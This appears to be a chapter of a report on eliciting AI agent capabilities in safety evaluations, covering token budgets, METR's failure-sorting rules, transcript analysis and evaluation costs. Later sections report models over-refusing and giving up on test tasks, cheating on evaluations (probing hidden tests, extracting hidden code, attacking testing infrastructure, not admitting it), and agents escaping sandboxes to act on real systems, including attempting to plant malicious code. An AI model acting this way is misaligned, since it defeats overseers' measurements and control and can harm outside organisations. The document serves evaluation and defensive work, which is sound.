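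McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total. Using ten attempts raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. A patient would struggle to benefit from the HealthBench gain, though, because they couldn't tell which of the ten answers a doctor would rate best.

On the other three benchmarks, where the agent works with tools over many steps, ten attempts added only three to six points. Ten attempts did better than a single attempt only near the largest budgets, because each shorter attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Three of the newer models did slightly worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split between attempts. For work of this kind, a team should usually make sure each attempt is long enough before adding more.

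### Why newer models gain more from large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues looked for three kinds of improvement between older and newer models. *Reach* is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts, *reliability* is how often it solves a task within its reach, and *efficiency* is how few tokens it needs to do so. Reach improved on all six benchmarks they could analyse this way, reliability on five, and efficiency on only four.

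Newer models therefore gain from large budgets mainly because they can solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. A small budget stops them before they finish, so they can look much like an older model that could never have solved the task. AISI's later work supports this explanation. On cyber and software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. AISI expects a week-long task to take billions.

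The token budget can have a large effect on a headline result. AISI estimated that the best models complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of 14 hours at the same rate with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's set in May 2026 took 12 hours. The larger budget also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper for models from the past year.

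AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit to track progress over time, partly because it makes models comparable. It acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. A fixed low budget is reasonable for tracking progress, but not for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

As the token budget grew, newer models' scores rose clearly faster than older models' on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little difference on the other three benchmarks. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

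Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, analysed benchmark results from models released over several years. Performance eventually levelled off in every period, though generally at a higher number of tokens in later periods. His curves combine results from different models, so they are weaker evidence than AISI's about any one model, but they are a reason not to assume that a rising curve will keep rising indefinitely.

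### METR's budget rule

Under METR's 2024 protocol, the compute available for a task should cost at least twice as much as the human labour needed to do it. METR didn't ask for more, partly because agents at the time made little use of much larger budgets, and partly because agents that cost far more than people wouldn't be economically competitive, which rules out some of the dangers it had in mind.

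The claim about agents is out of date for cyber tasks, but the rule is still sound because tokens are cheap compared with skilled labour. If a security specialist costs $100 an hour, METR's minimum for a one-hour task is $200, more than three times the most AISI paid for a run with a 50-million-token limit. The minimum is at least $60 for any task that would take the specialist more than 18 minutes. A run at AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens would cost less than METR's minimum for almost any task.

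The rule also gives longer tasks more money, which fits AISI's finding that they need more tokens. The budget may still be tight for very long tasks. A 40-hour task would get $8,000, enough for about 6.7 billion tokens at $60 per 50 million. AISI estimates that a week's work takes billions of tokens, so there might be few left over for mistakes.

METR's minimum is too low for an attacker who would pay more than the normal price of labour. Someone who can't find a specialist willing to commit a crime might spend several times a specialist's wage on running an agent. METR accepts that a model could be dangerous at such prices, and the rule is only a minimum.

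The protocol also lets a team stop hard tasks early if the model is obviously unlikely to succeed. That exception now needs care, since a run that looks hopeless at 10 million tokens may still succeed later.

### Choosing a stopping point

A team often can't copy the budget from an earlier test because it wasn't reported. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues looked at on their seven benchmarks, 42 gave no token limit. It is better to choose a budget by running the agent on the development set and plotting its success against the tokens it used.

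The team starts by estimating how much the attacker it is worried about could spend on one attempt, how many attempts they could make, and whether they could recognise a success. The spending estimate sets the length of the longest run. If the team can't estimate this spending, METR's rule gives a reasonable minimum.

**The team should run several long attempts at each task.** For each success, it records how many tokens the agent had used, then plots the share of attempts that had succeeded by 1 million tokens, 2 million, 4 million and so on. One set of long runs is enough to draw the whole curve. However, METR (2026) notes that results at different points in a long run match those of separate shorter runs only if the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller budget. An agent told it has only 2 million tokens might take a quicker approach. The team should therefore tell the agent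 its budget, and repeat some tasks with a smaller one to check whether this changes the results.

**Checking whether the curve has levelled off.** McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if the last doubling of the budget implies a gain of less than 1 point for every tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, 0.3 points is one or two successes out of 500, which could easily be chance. A team should check how much leaving out some tasks or adding attempts changes the curve, rather than rely on the cutoff alone.

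**The team should check how the failed attempts ended.** If many ran out of tokens, a larger budget may help. If they ended earlier, raising the limit will do nothing by itself. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, more than 90% of the unsolved attempts ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. A turn limit, a timeout or lost memory can also make scores level off as the budget grows, and the team should fix these problems before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

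**The expense of further successes is not enough reason to stop raising the budget.** AISI and Irregular suggest looking at *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the spending limit per attempt rises, this usually falls at first, then rises as hopeless runs use up more money. Suppose 100 attempts with a $5 limit cost $400 in total and produce 40 successes, or $10 each. With a $20 limit, they cost $1,200 and produce 50 successes, or $24 each. The $5 limit is better value, but it misses ten successes that would cost another $80 each, which a serious attacker might be willing to pay.

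If the curve levels off and the failed attempts don't suggest another cause, the team can use a budget from the flat part for the final test. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget the team can use, the team should report the score as a lower bound. Suppose the success rate was 35% at 25 million tokens and 39% at 50 million. An accurate report would be: "The agent succeeded in 39% of attempts with 50 million tokens each, and the last doubling of the budget added four points. We expect a higher score with more tokens."

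The team can also estimate how close the model is to a danger threshold. If each further doubling added four points, the agent would reach 50% at about 340 million tokens, or roughly $400 an attempt at $60 per 50 million tokens. If the attacker could afford this, the developer should either pay for longer runs or treat the threshold as crossed. The estimate is a reason for caution, but it is uncertain because the curve may flatten before then and AISI is still working on ways to predict the results of long runs from cheaper ones.

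## Improving the agent and sorting its failures

If an agent stops halfway through a task to ask a question and nobody is there to answer, a larger token budget won't help. Someone has to read the run to find the problem, then fix it. A team can fix whatever it likes during development, but the final test needs limits. Without any fixes, a crashed server would count as evidence that the model is safe, but with unlimited fixes, staff could help the agent to a success it would never have reached alone. To set these limits, METR's elicitation guidelines sort failures into three kinds, each with its own rule.

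### METR's procedure

The team starts with basic elicitation. It trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, then gives it a command line, room to reason and a way to manage tasks too long for its context window. At this point, the new model shouldn't be noticeably worse than older ones at basic skills such as calling tools in the right format. A team with several versions of the model or scaffold should use whichever scores highest.

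The team then runs the agent on the development set, reads the failed runs and sorts the failures.

| Kind of failure | Two of METR's examples | Rule for the development set | Rule for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a simple fix works on nearly every task | The agent describes how to do the task instead of doing it; a delay makes an interactive step expire | Fix every one | Fix every one, or count the run as a success |
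| Real: no obvious fix | The agent reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the run | Make a good-faith attempt to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff: an easy fix for this task may hurt on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browsing tool misreads one website | Fix the most important ones | Leave the rest as failures |

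During development, the team may also decide to correct a particular type of failure by hand, but it must then do so on both sets.

In the grocery example, if the agent totals eleven months and leaves the family to total December, the failure is spurious. If by November it has forgotten what the prompt said about refunds, the failure is real. If it rechecks every line and runs out of tokens while working on August, the failure reflects a tradeoff, because telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

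Similar mistakes can be either spurious or real failures. If an agent doesn't know today's date, one extra line in every prompt fixes the problem, so the failure is spurious, but if it lacks a fact that matters for only one task, the failure is real. When the problem is a habit of the model, METR looks for mistakes that an attentive person could spot and correct without special knowledge, and that mostly go in the same direction. An agent that always assumes tasks are easier than they are fits this description, but one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will need does not.

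A "real" failure (the quotation marks are METR's) isn't necessarily a limit of the model. It may come from a scaffold that would take a lot of labour to improve, so the failures that remain after this procedure can still be part of the elicitation gap.

The team repeats the cycle until it has fixed every spurious failure and dealt with every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, it may stop after addressing the five biggest causes of failure. METR thinks a developer's team failing to make large gains in a month is moderately good evidence that nobody else could make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and progress in the field may later make such gains easy.

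The team then runs the agent on the test set and again reads every failed run. For a spurious failure, it can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue from there, or count the run as a success. All other failures count against the agent unless the team decided during development to correct that type by hand. The team summarises each one so that an outsider can compare the summary with the transcript and check whether the team followed the rules.

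Counting a run that failed because of a technical fault as a success is the easiest correction but probably the least accurate. If a server crashes on the third step of forty, the run doesn't show whether the agent could have done the rest. Rerunning is better, though it can still raise the score a little because only failed runs get another chance. METR worries more about corrections that lower the score. If excluding or repeating runs lowers the score significantly, METR treats this as evidence that the team is gaming the test.

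### How METR works now

When METR published the procedure in 2024, it had not yet used it for a full evaluation and had no experiments showing that the three kinds of failure behave differently. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR suggested testing the whole procedure on a well-known model such as GPT-4 to see whether the score looked reasonable. It also suggested testing it on a password-locked model to see whether the model scored as well as it would without the lock.

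METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes repairs to the tasks themselves. METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks, updated 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing descriptions, errors in the scoring code, or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. Repairing a faulty task saves a team from correcting the same spurious failure for every new model.

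METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, AISI's testing platform, and ran five models on both to see whether the results changed. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old platform, probably because they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and prompts. On the new set of tasks, the three models METR tried on both platforms had very similar time horizons.

METR still corrects some individual runs. In its comparison with Claude Code and Codex, it rescored correct answers that had failed because of stray spaces. But *Time Horizon 1.1* doesn't mention the three categories, so it is unclear whether METR's staff still sort failures by the 2024 rules.

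### How a few corrections can change the result

METR's 2024 protocol turns the agent's success rates into a single score in hours. It groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person, and each level covers tasks about four times as long as the one below. The team averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages to get *L*. The score is then

*H* = 4^*L*/60 hours.

If an agent solves every task in levels 0, 1 and 2 but none of the longer ones, its *L* is 3 and its score is 4³ = 64 minutes, the upper limit of level 2. An agent with mixed results gets an intermediate score.

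In the example below, the rates before correction are invented. Those after correction come from one of METR's own examples.

| Level | Time a person needs | Success rate before fixing spurious failures | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4–16 minutes | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 16–64 minutes | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | About 1–4 hours | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | About 4–16 hours | 0 | 0.1 |
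| ***L*** | | **2.64** | **3.34** |
| ***H*** | | **39 minutes** | **1.7 hours** |

The correction raises the model's score above METR's deliberately cautious one-hour threshold. If a model scores below the threshold, METR thinks that keeping it, deploying it, or building a version with up to four times the effective compute is unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. A score above the threshold doesn't show that the model is dangerous, and METR expects that the right response will often be to delay and build better tests.

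Correcting very few runs can change the outcome. If levels 2 to 4 each had ten runs, the whole correction would involve seven of the 30 runs. Correcting three would bring the score to 59 minutes, and correcting a fourth would bring it to 68. In a close case like this, the result depends on whether one tester thinks one failure was spurious, which is a good reason to have someone else read the transcripts.

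This score is different from the 50% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements. Both are in hours, but comparing a current time horizon with the 2024 one-hour line would be a mistake.

### AISI's checklist

METR's rules mostly cover what to do after a failure, while the AI Security Institute's (AISI) 2025 checklist deals more with how to run the experiments that improve the agent. AISI spent two months standardising this work across its teams so that researchers could reproduce and compare each other's results.

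The checklist begins with a suitable baseline, such as the score of a simple agent on the same tasks. Without one, a team that adds a new tool and gets 60% can't tell whether the tool helped. Researchers should also run a pilot study, a small trial before the main experiment. A pilot can show with little effort, for example, that a file is missing from half the tasks.

Another item is data leakage, where information about the test tasks gets into the development work. This can easily happen when a tester reads a failed test run and adds a hint to the prompt. METR's rule that real failures must stand once testing has begun helps prevent this.

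AISI's researchers also report methods that didn't work. This saves colleagues from trying them again, and it makes the methods that seemed to work easier to judge, because readers know how many were tried. If a team tests twenty useless prompts, each at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to help, assuming the tests are independent.

The rest of the checklist covers the quality of the agent. Researchers look for egregious failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly, and try the prompting methods that could plausibly improve its performance.

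### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

All of this depends on someone reading the runs, which is difficult when there are thousands. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, published in October 2025, describes an early attempt to do this systematically. AISI had nine models attempt 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long. The models came from two developers, which AISI calls A and B, and the newest model from each solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

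UK AISI then checked whether anything other than a lack of skill had lowered the scores. Staff read failed runs from ten tasks to get an idea of what went wrong. They counted messages and tool calls across all the transcripts, searched for telltale phrases, and had GPT-4.1 label individual messages in a smaller sample.

One model, B4, refused to do much of the test. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in these were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It typically entered these refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

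How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on which tasks it refused. AISI counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. If B4 had refused 30% of attempts at random, it would still have made several serious attempts at nearly every task. But if it always refused certain tasks, it would have scored zero on those whatever its ability. There are signs that it did. AISI looked at failed attempts on ten tasks that no model had solved, and on seven of them B4 had hardly used its two main tools for running commands and code.

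Other models gave up. On unsolved tasks, 20–60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 said that the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave instructions to a user who didn't exist. These three models also called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although AISI had told them to call one every time. By METR's definition, many of these failures would be spurious. Two of developer A's models barely used their reasoning mode, even though AISI had set it to "high".

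The results for B5 show why AISI recommends using more than one method. A phrase search found a refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%, while GPT-4.1 flagged almost none of B5's messages. The phrase search counted a transcript if the phrase appeared even once. AISI reported GPT-4.1's labels as a share of messages, so an occasional refusal would hardly show up.

AISI didn't fix these problems and rerun the tests, so it doesn't know how many more tasks the models could have solved. It also only spot-checked GPT-4.1's labels. Still, the study shows that a pass rate can hide serious faults. Finding them needn't cost much, since checking 90 long transcripts for one type of statement cost about £30.

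UK AISI and Meridian Labs later built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this kind of search. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made programs, called scanners, that look for refusals, signs that a model knows it is in a test, and calls to tools that aren't available. If a scanner finds calls to a missing tool, the team can install it. Before relying on a scanner, the team should compare a sample of its labels with human readers' labels.

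### Following a single long run

Searching for known problems is less useful when a tester doesn't know what went wrong. A long run can include dozens of subagents working in parallel, and the final score doesn't show where the time went. In October 2026, AISI and Meridian Labs released a tool for examining such runs. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool puts the events of a run on one timeline, including messages from people, memory compactions, subagents and token use. A language model labels what the agent was doing at each point, and a reader can click through to the original text.

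Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write a paper about it. The main agent started 79 subagents, and together they generated almost 13 million tokens. A human operator sent 57 messages, mostly to help with permissions and other practical problems.

The agent and its subagents did very little work on new ideas. They used about 7.8 million tokens reviewing the paper, 2.9 million writing it, and only about 22,000 thinking of solutions. The labelling model marked two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses.

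METR's categories are hard to apply here. The permission problems look spurious, since someone could set up access properly before the next run. The lack of ideas might be a limit of the model, or the scaffold might have led the model to keep polishing the paper. Some of the model's reasoning might also be missing from the transcript. Pilditch and colleagues say that Transect can't distinguish these explanations by itself. A team could learn more by repeating the run, requiring the agent to compare several ideas before it starts writing, and checking whether the result improves.

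The labels are also uncertain. Opus 4.7 labelled its own run five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of the outputs. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but a model can make the same mistake five times. Pilditch and colleagues would need independent labels from human experts to know how often the model was right. They allow only one main label per output, so hypothesis-forming that happened alongside other work may have gone uncounted.

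### Overfitting, memorised answers and lucky guesses

Every method so far is meant to find successes that a test has missed. Testers also have to look for successes that don't reflect the ability they want to measure.

One cause is overfitting, where changes to the agent help on the development tasks but not on others. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning sign, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two. Overfitting can also make a test score too low, if advice that helped on the development tasks hurts performance on new ones. METR therefore suggests also running a less heavily tuned agent on the test set. If that agent scores higher, the tuning has hurt performance.

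A developer can also overfit its model before any outside tester sees it. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which is where leading models' time horizons were in 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could train its model on similar ones, perhaps without intending to affect the result. A reply to the post objected that the evidence also includes six years of earlier models and similar trends in other datasets. This defends the overall trend well, but a safety decision depends on the result for one particular model, which those 14 tasks could greatly affect.

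Memorised answers are harder to spot because a correct solution looks the same whether the model worked it out or remembered it. The steps the agent took can help distinguish the two. According to METR's instructions for some tasks, a person would normally have to write a program, test it and correct it several times. An agent that writes a working program straight away may have seen the solution before. High scores combined with poor reasoning are also suspicious. If memorisation has significantly raised the score on a task, METR removes the task and recalculates the weights of the others.

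A lucky guess often produces a large difference between attempts. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task. The pattern of success across difficulty levels can also reveal problems. In another METR example, an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks that take a person several minutes and on 20% of those that take more than 64 hours. The formula gives it a score of 2.8 hours, but METR would assume this is misleading, because the agent may have failed the short tasks due to poor elicitation and guessed its way through some of the long ones.

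METR makes successes harder to discard than failures. When a success looks suspicious, METR recommends changing and rerunning the task only if there is a clear bug, or if people who try the task again find it significantly easier than before.

### Cheating

Agents can also reach the right answer by breaking the rules. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked for this behaviour had tried to cheat in its cyber tests without being prompted to. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't part of the task, or probed the testing software for the answer.

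The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of attempted cheating ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI used a second model to review each run for attempts, and considers the rates lower bounds because the reviewer may have missed some. The rates don't measure how many runs succeeded by cheating.

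AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, but a more capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to detect. One model received a task that was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI's setup mistake had caused a security incident, whereas in the past it would have produced only a spurious failure.

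Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half of the time. Reading their written reasoning was not enough either, because they often cheated without discussing it. AISI therefore has people review transcripts for all its published capability results. As far as it knows, no cheating has inflated those results.

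The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test transcripts for cheating. There were too many for people to read them all, so it used language models to help, as its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains. CAISI found cases of successful cheating, including models that had looked up walkthroughs and answers to capture-the-flag challenges online.

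Cutting off internet access would stop agents from looking up answers, but it would also stop them from reading the manuals that a real attacker could use. A possible compromise is to allow only approved websites, as AISI did in its transcript study. Old puzzles will still be a problem if the model saw their published solutions in training.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's strongest models, because the model cheated. METR (2026) detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

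METR's standard rule is to count a cheating attempt as a failure. This gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

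The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and the entire difference comes from how METR scored the same runs. METR estimated in January that time horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, they would take more than a year to grow that much.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The 270-hour estimate gives the model credit for work it may not have been able to do, and is far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. The 11.3-hour estimate may be too low, because it counts runs where the model cheated as failures, even though the model might have solved those tasks without cheating.

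Cheating also fits awkwardly into METR's 2024 categories. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. If clearer instructions would have made GPT-5.6 Sol work honestly, some of these runs were arguably spurious failures, and the 2024 rules would call for a fix and a rerun. If no simple instruction would have worked, they belong in another category. To find out, METR would have to close the loopholes, clarify the rules and rerun the tasks.

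METR nevertheless concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The benchmark scores are the more useful evidence, although they came from the developer. The trend can show what to expect from a typical new model, but a safety test also has to detect a model that is well ahead of the trend.

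## What elicitation costs in people, time, money and security

Retesting GPT-5.6 Sol on repaired tasks would take money and staff time from METR. In its 2024 protocol, METR aimed for an evaluation that a small team could complete in around a month with a few million dollars. This is cheap compared with training a frontier model, but METR still called its evaluations relatively expensive. It hoped to find cheaper approximations so that developers could reserve the full version for the highest-stakes decisions.

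### What the money pays for

The cost of writing tasks and trying them on people depends on the size of the suite, not on how many models the team later tests. Subject experts must write each task and confirm that it can be solved. In 2024 the AI Security Institute said that building its test suites had taken thousands of hours. The team also needs *human baselines*, records of how long skilled people take on the same tasks, and long tasks account for most of that expense. Typical tasks at METR's seven difficulty levels take from 2 minutes to 128 hours. Completing one at each level would take about 171 hours, three-quarters of them on the longest task.

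The engineering time needed grows mainly with the number of models, because an agent that suits one model may not suit the next. Model usage and transcript reading grow with the number of both tasks and models. If all 6,390 transcripts in AISI's 2025 study of nine models were 10,000 words long, reading them at 250 words a minute would take one person 4,260 hours, more than two working years. A tenth model would add about 473 hours.

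Server costs rise with the number of runs. The *sandbox*, an isolated environment that keeps the agent away from other systems, is mostly a fixed cost. However, the team should check it again before testing a more capable model, which may find a way out that the previous model did not find.

Organisations also have to keep building harder tests as models improve. METR based its original time horizons on tasks that mostly took people eight hours or less. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, so METR has to design longer tasks. In April 2026 AISI was using The Last Ones, a cyber test that simulates a weakly defended network. It has since had to build a series of harder simulations, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift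 in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have already solved the hardest of these in every completed run.

### A sample budget

The budget below is for one suite of 150 cyber tasks, 50 for development and 100 for the final test. Each task takes a skilled person four hours. The cost of $10 per run is roughly AISI's average with a limit of 50 million tokens. All other figures are assumptions, including a flat rate of $100 an hour for all staff.

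| Item | Assumption | Once per suite | For each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking tasks | 150 tasks × 20 hours | $300,000 | – |
| Human baselines | 150 tasks × 2 people × 4 hours | $120,000 | – |
| Secure test environment | 2 engineers for 8 weeks, then 80 hours of monitoring per model | $64,000 | $8,000 |
| Engineers improving the agent | 3 people for 4 weeks | – | $48,000 |
| Subject experts judging runs | 80 hours | – | $8,000 |
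| Transcript reading | 200 development runs and 500 failed test runs × 30 minutes | – | $35,000 |
| Model usage | 1,000 development runs and 1,000 test runs × $10 | – | $20,000 |
| Servers | Flat sum | – | $5,000 |
| **Total** | | **$484,000** | **$124,000** |

Labour makes up about 96% of the $608,000 cost of testing the first model and 80% of the cost of testing each later one. Testing five models before the suite stops being useful would bring the average down to about $221,000 per model. Each model takes 990 hours of work, or about six people for a month. That workload fits METR's aim only if the tasks and baselines already exist.

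The result depends heavily on the cost per run. At about $50 a run, model usage would cost as much as the staff time for each model. METR's rule that the compute available should cost at least twice the human labour would allow $800 for each run of a four-hour task. If every run in the final test used the full amount, model usage alone would cost $800,000. For a 128-hour task, the rule allows $25,600 a run, so ten runs of each of ten tasks could cost $2.56 million, most or all of METR's few million dollars. Labour is therefore the main expense while tasks take hours and agents solve them cheaply, but compute could overtake it as suites move to tasks that take weeks.

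AISI has released optstop, a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. If it halved the number of final test runs in the sample budget, the team would save $5,000 in model usage and $12,500 in reading time, assuming the same share of runs failed. The saving in reading time would be larger if salaries were higher, as is likely for AI engineers.

### Staff, budgets and time

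A single suite covers one area of risk, and a full evaluation needs several. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the staff for this. It had over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. Two years later, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put its total staff at roughly 100 and its government funding at £360 million, or about $480 million. The staff figures count different groups, so they don't show exactly how fast AISI grew. The funding also pays for grants and other research, so it doesn't show how much elicitation costs.

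CAISI, the American counterpart, will receive about $10 million this year, according to the same article. If a full evaluation on METR's plan cost $3 million, three would use nearly all of that. METR's *Progress Report*, which covers December 2025 to February 2026, mentions heavy investment in hiring but gives no headcount or budget, so it doesn't show how METR's present costs compare with its 2024 aim.

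A large budget is of limited use if the team gets the model late. AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, but testing could have begun before the announcement, so we can't infer its length from that gap. AISI's sandbagging game is better evidence of what a short test can miss. The blue team had about 48 person-hours per model and missed one sandbagger for lack of time.

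AISI had no time to test some models before their release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving AISI access beforehand. The White House then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that in October the UK's AI minister announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. He was confident about the latest generation but less confident about how long any such agreement would last. AISI can test a model after its release, but the results then come too late to affect the decision to release it.

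### When agents reached real systems

Until the summer of 2026, a team could treat the sandbox as a modest engineering expense. Then several organisations found that agents in cyber tests had acted against real systems outside the sandbox. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models escaped the test through a previously unknown flaw in the evaluation infrastructure, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

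Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had reached the systems of real organisations. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of those organisations hadn't noticed. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company running the tests. Investigating such a mistake by reading every transcript, at half an hour each, would take 70,500 hours, or about 40 working years, so a search on that scale needs software to find the few worth reading.

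Irregular also ran tests for OpenAI and Meta in which models reached outside systems. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same underlying issue in one evaluation scenario. Hiring a specialist firm saves each developer from building its own test environment, but one faulty setup can then affect several developers. The commentary argues that evaluators should be able to tell a customer months later whether its runs used a faulty configuration. This requires detailed records of every test, which add to the expense.

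AISI's case was different because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and ended all the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

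### Pauses and new security rules

By 30 July Anthropic had suspended every cyber evaluation that could reach the public internet. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the pause in external tests of unreleased models lasted "several weeks", while internal tests stopped only briefly. Anthropic announced on 31 August that external tests had resumed. It had added a classifier, a program that checks for attempts to escape the test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

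The changes also add work for outside evaluators. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic now expects them to use hardened sandboxes with no internet access, monitor runs continuously and check whether each task can be solved. Before the main test, they must also have the model look for flaws in the sandbox under close human supervision. Small evaluators may find these demands hard to meet, and the 80 hours of monitoring in the sample budget would probably not be enough if someone had to watch every run live.

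Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy projects, according to Dey in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. That is more than AISI's entire staff. At the sample budget's $100 an hour, 150 engineers would cost $2.4 million a month, though much of their work would protect the company as a whole rather than its tests.

AISI's highest-risk cyber tests were on hold for about two months. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that AISI could resume most of its evaluation work that week. Several AISI teams had worked on the security changes, with help from the NCSC. The pause was longer than the month METR had set aside for a whole evaluation, although AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September.

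AISI made three changes. It now requires teams to justify turning on internet access. It introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run, because its general security monitoring had caught the July behaviour only after it happened. It now also expects test designers to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and to limit in advance what the model could do. This includes checking that each task can be solved as intended, because faulty prompts in some of the July runs had led agents to conclude that the tasks couldn't be. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, so better prompts alone wouldn't have prevented the incident.

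### Realism against containment

AISI had given its agents internet access so they could download the tools they needed, as a human attacker would. It had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers so they couldn't end a run early. Both choices were good elicitation practice, but they also gave a capable agent, working persistently on a hard task, a way to reach real people.

Extra runs have the same drawback. Repeated attempts help a tester find a rare success, but they also turn up rare misbehaviour, which the containment system has to stop every time. If an agent goes out of bounds in one run in a thousand and the runs are independent, the 2,000 runs in the sample budget have about an 86% chance of including at least one such case.

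Restrictions make the test safer but can make the model look less capable. An agent may need something it can't download, or a false alarm may end a legitimate run, and the score will drop if the team counts every such run as a failure.

A team can recover some of this performance by putting copies of manuals and software inside the sandbox. Someone has to guess what the agent will need, keep the copies up to date and add anything the transcripts show is missing. The team could also run harmless tasks with and without internet access to estimate how much the restriction lowers the score, then allow for this in the safety margin. But the estimate might not carry over to dangerous tasks, where an agent may rely more on specialised tools.

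## Reporting the result and what it can support

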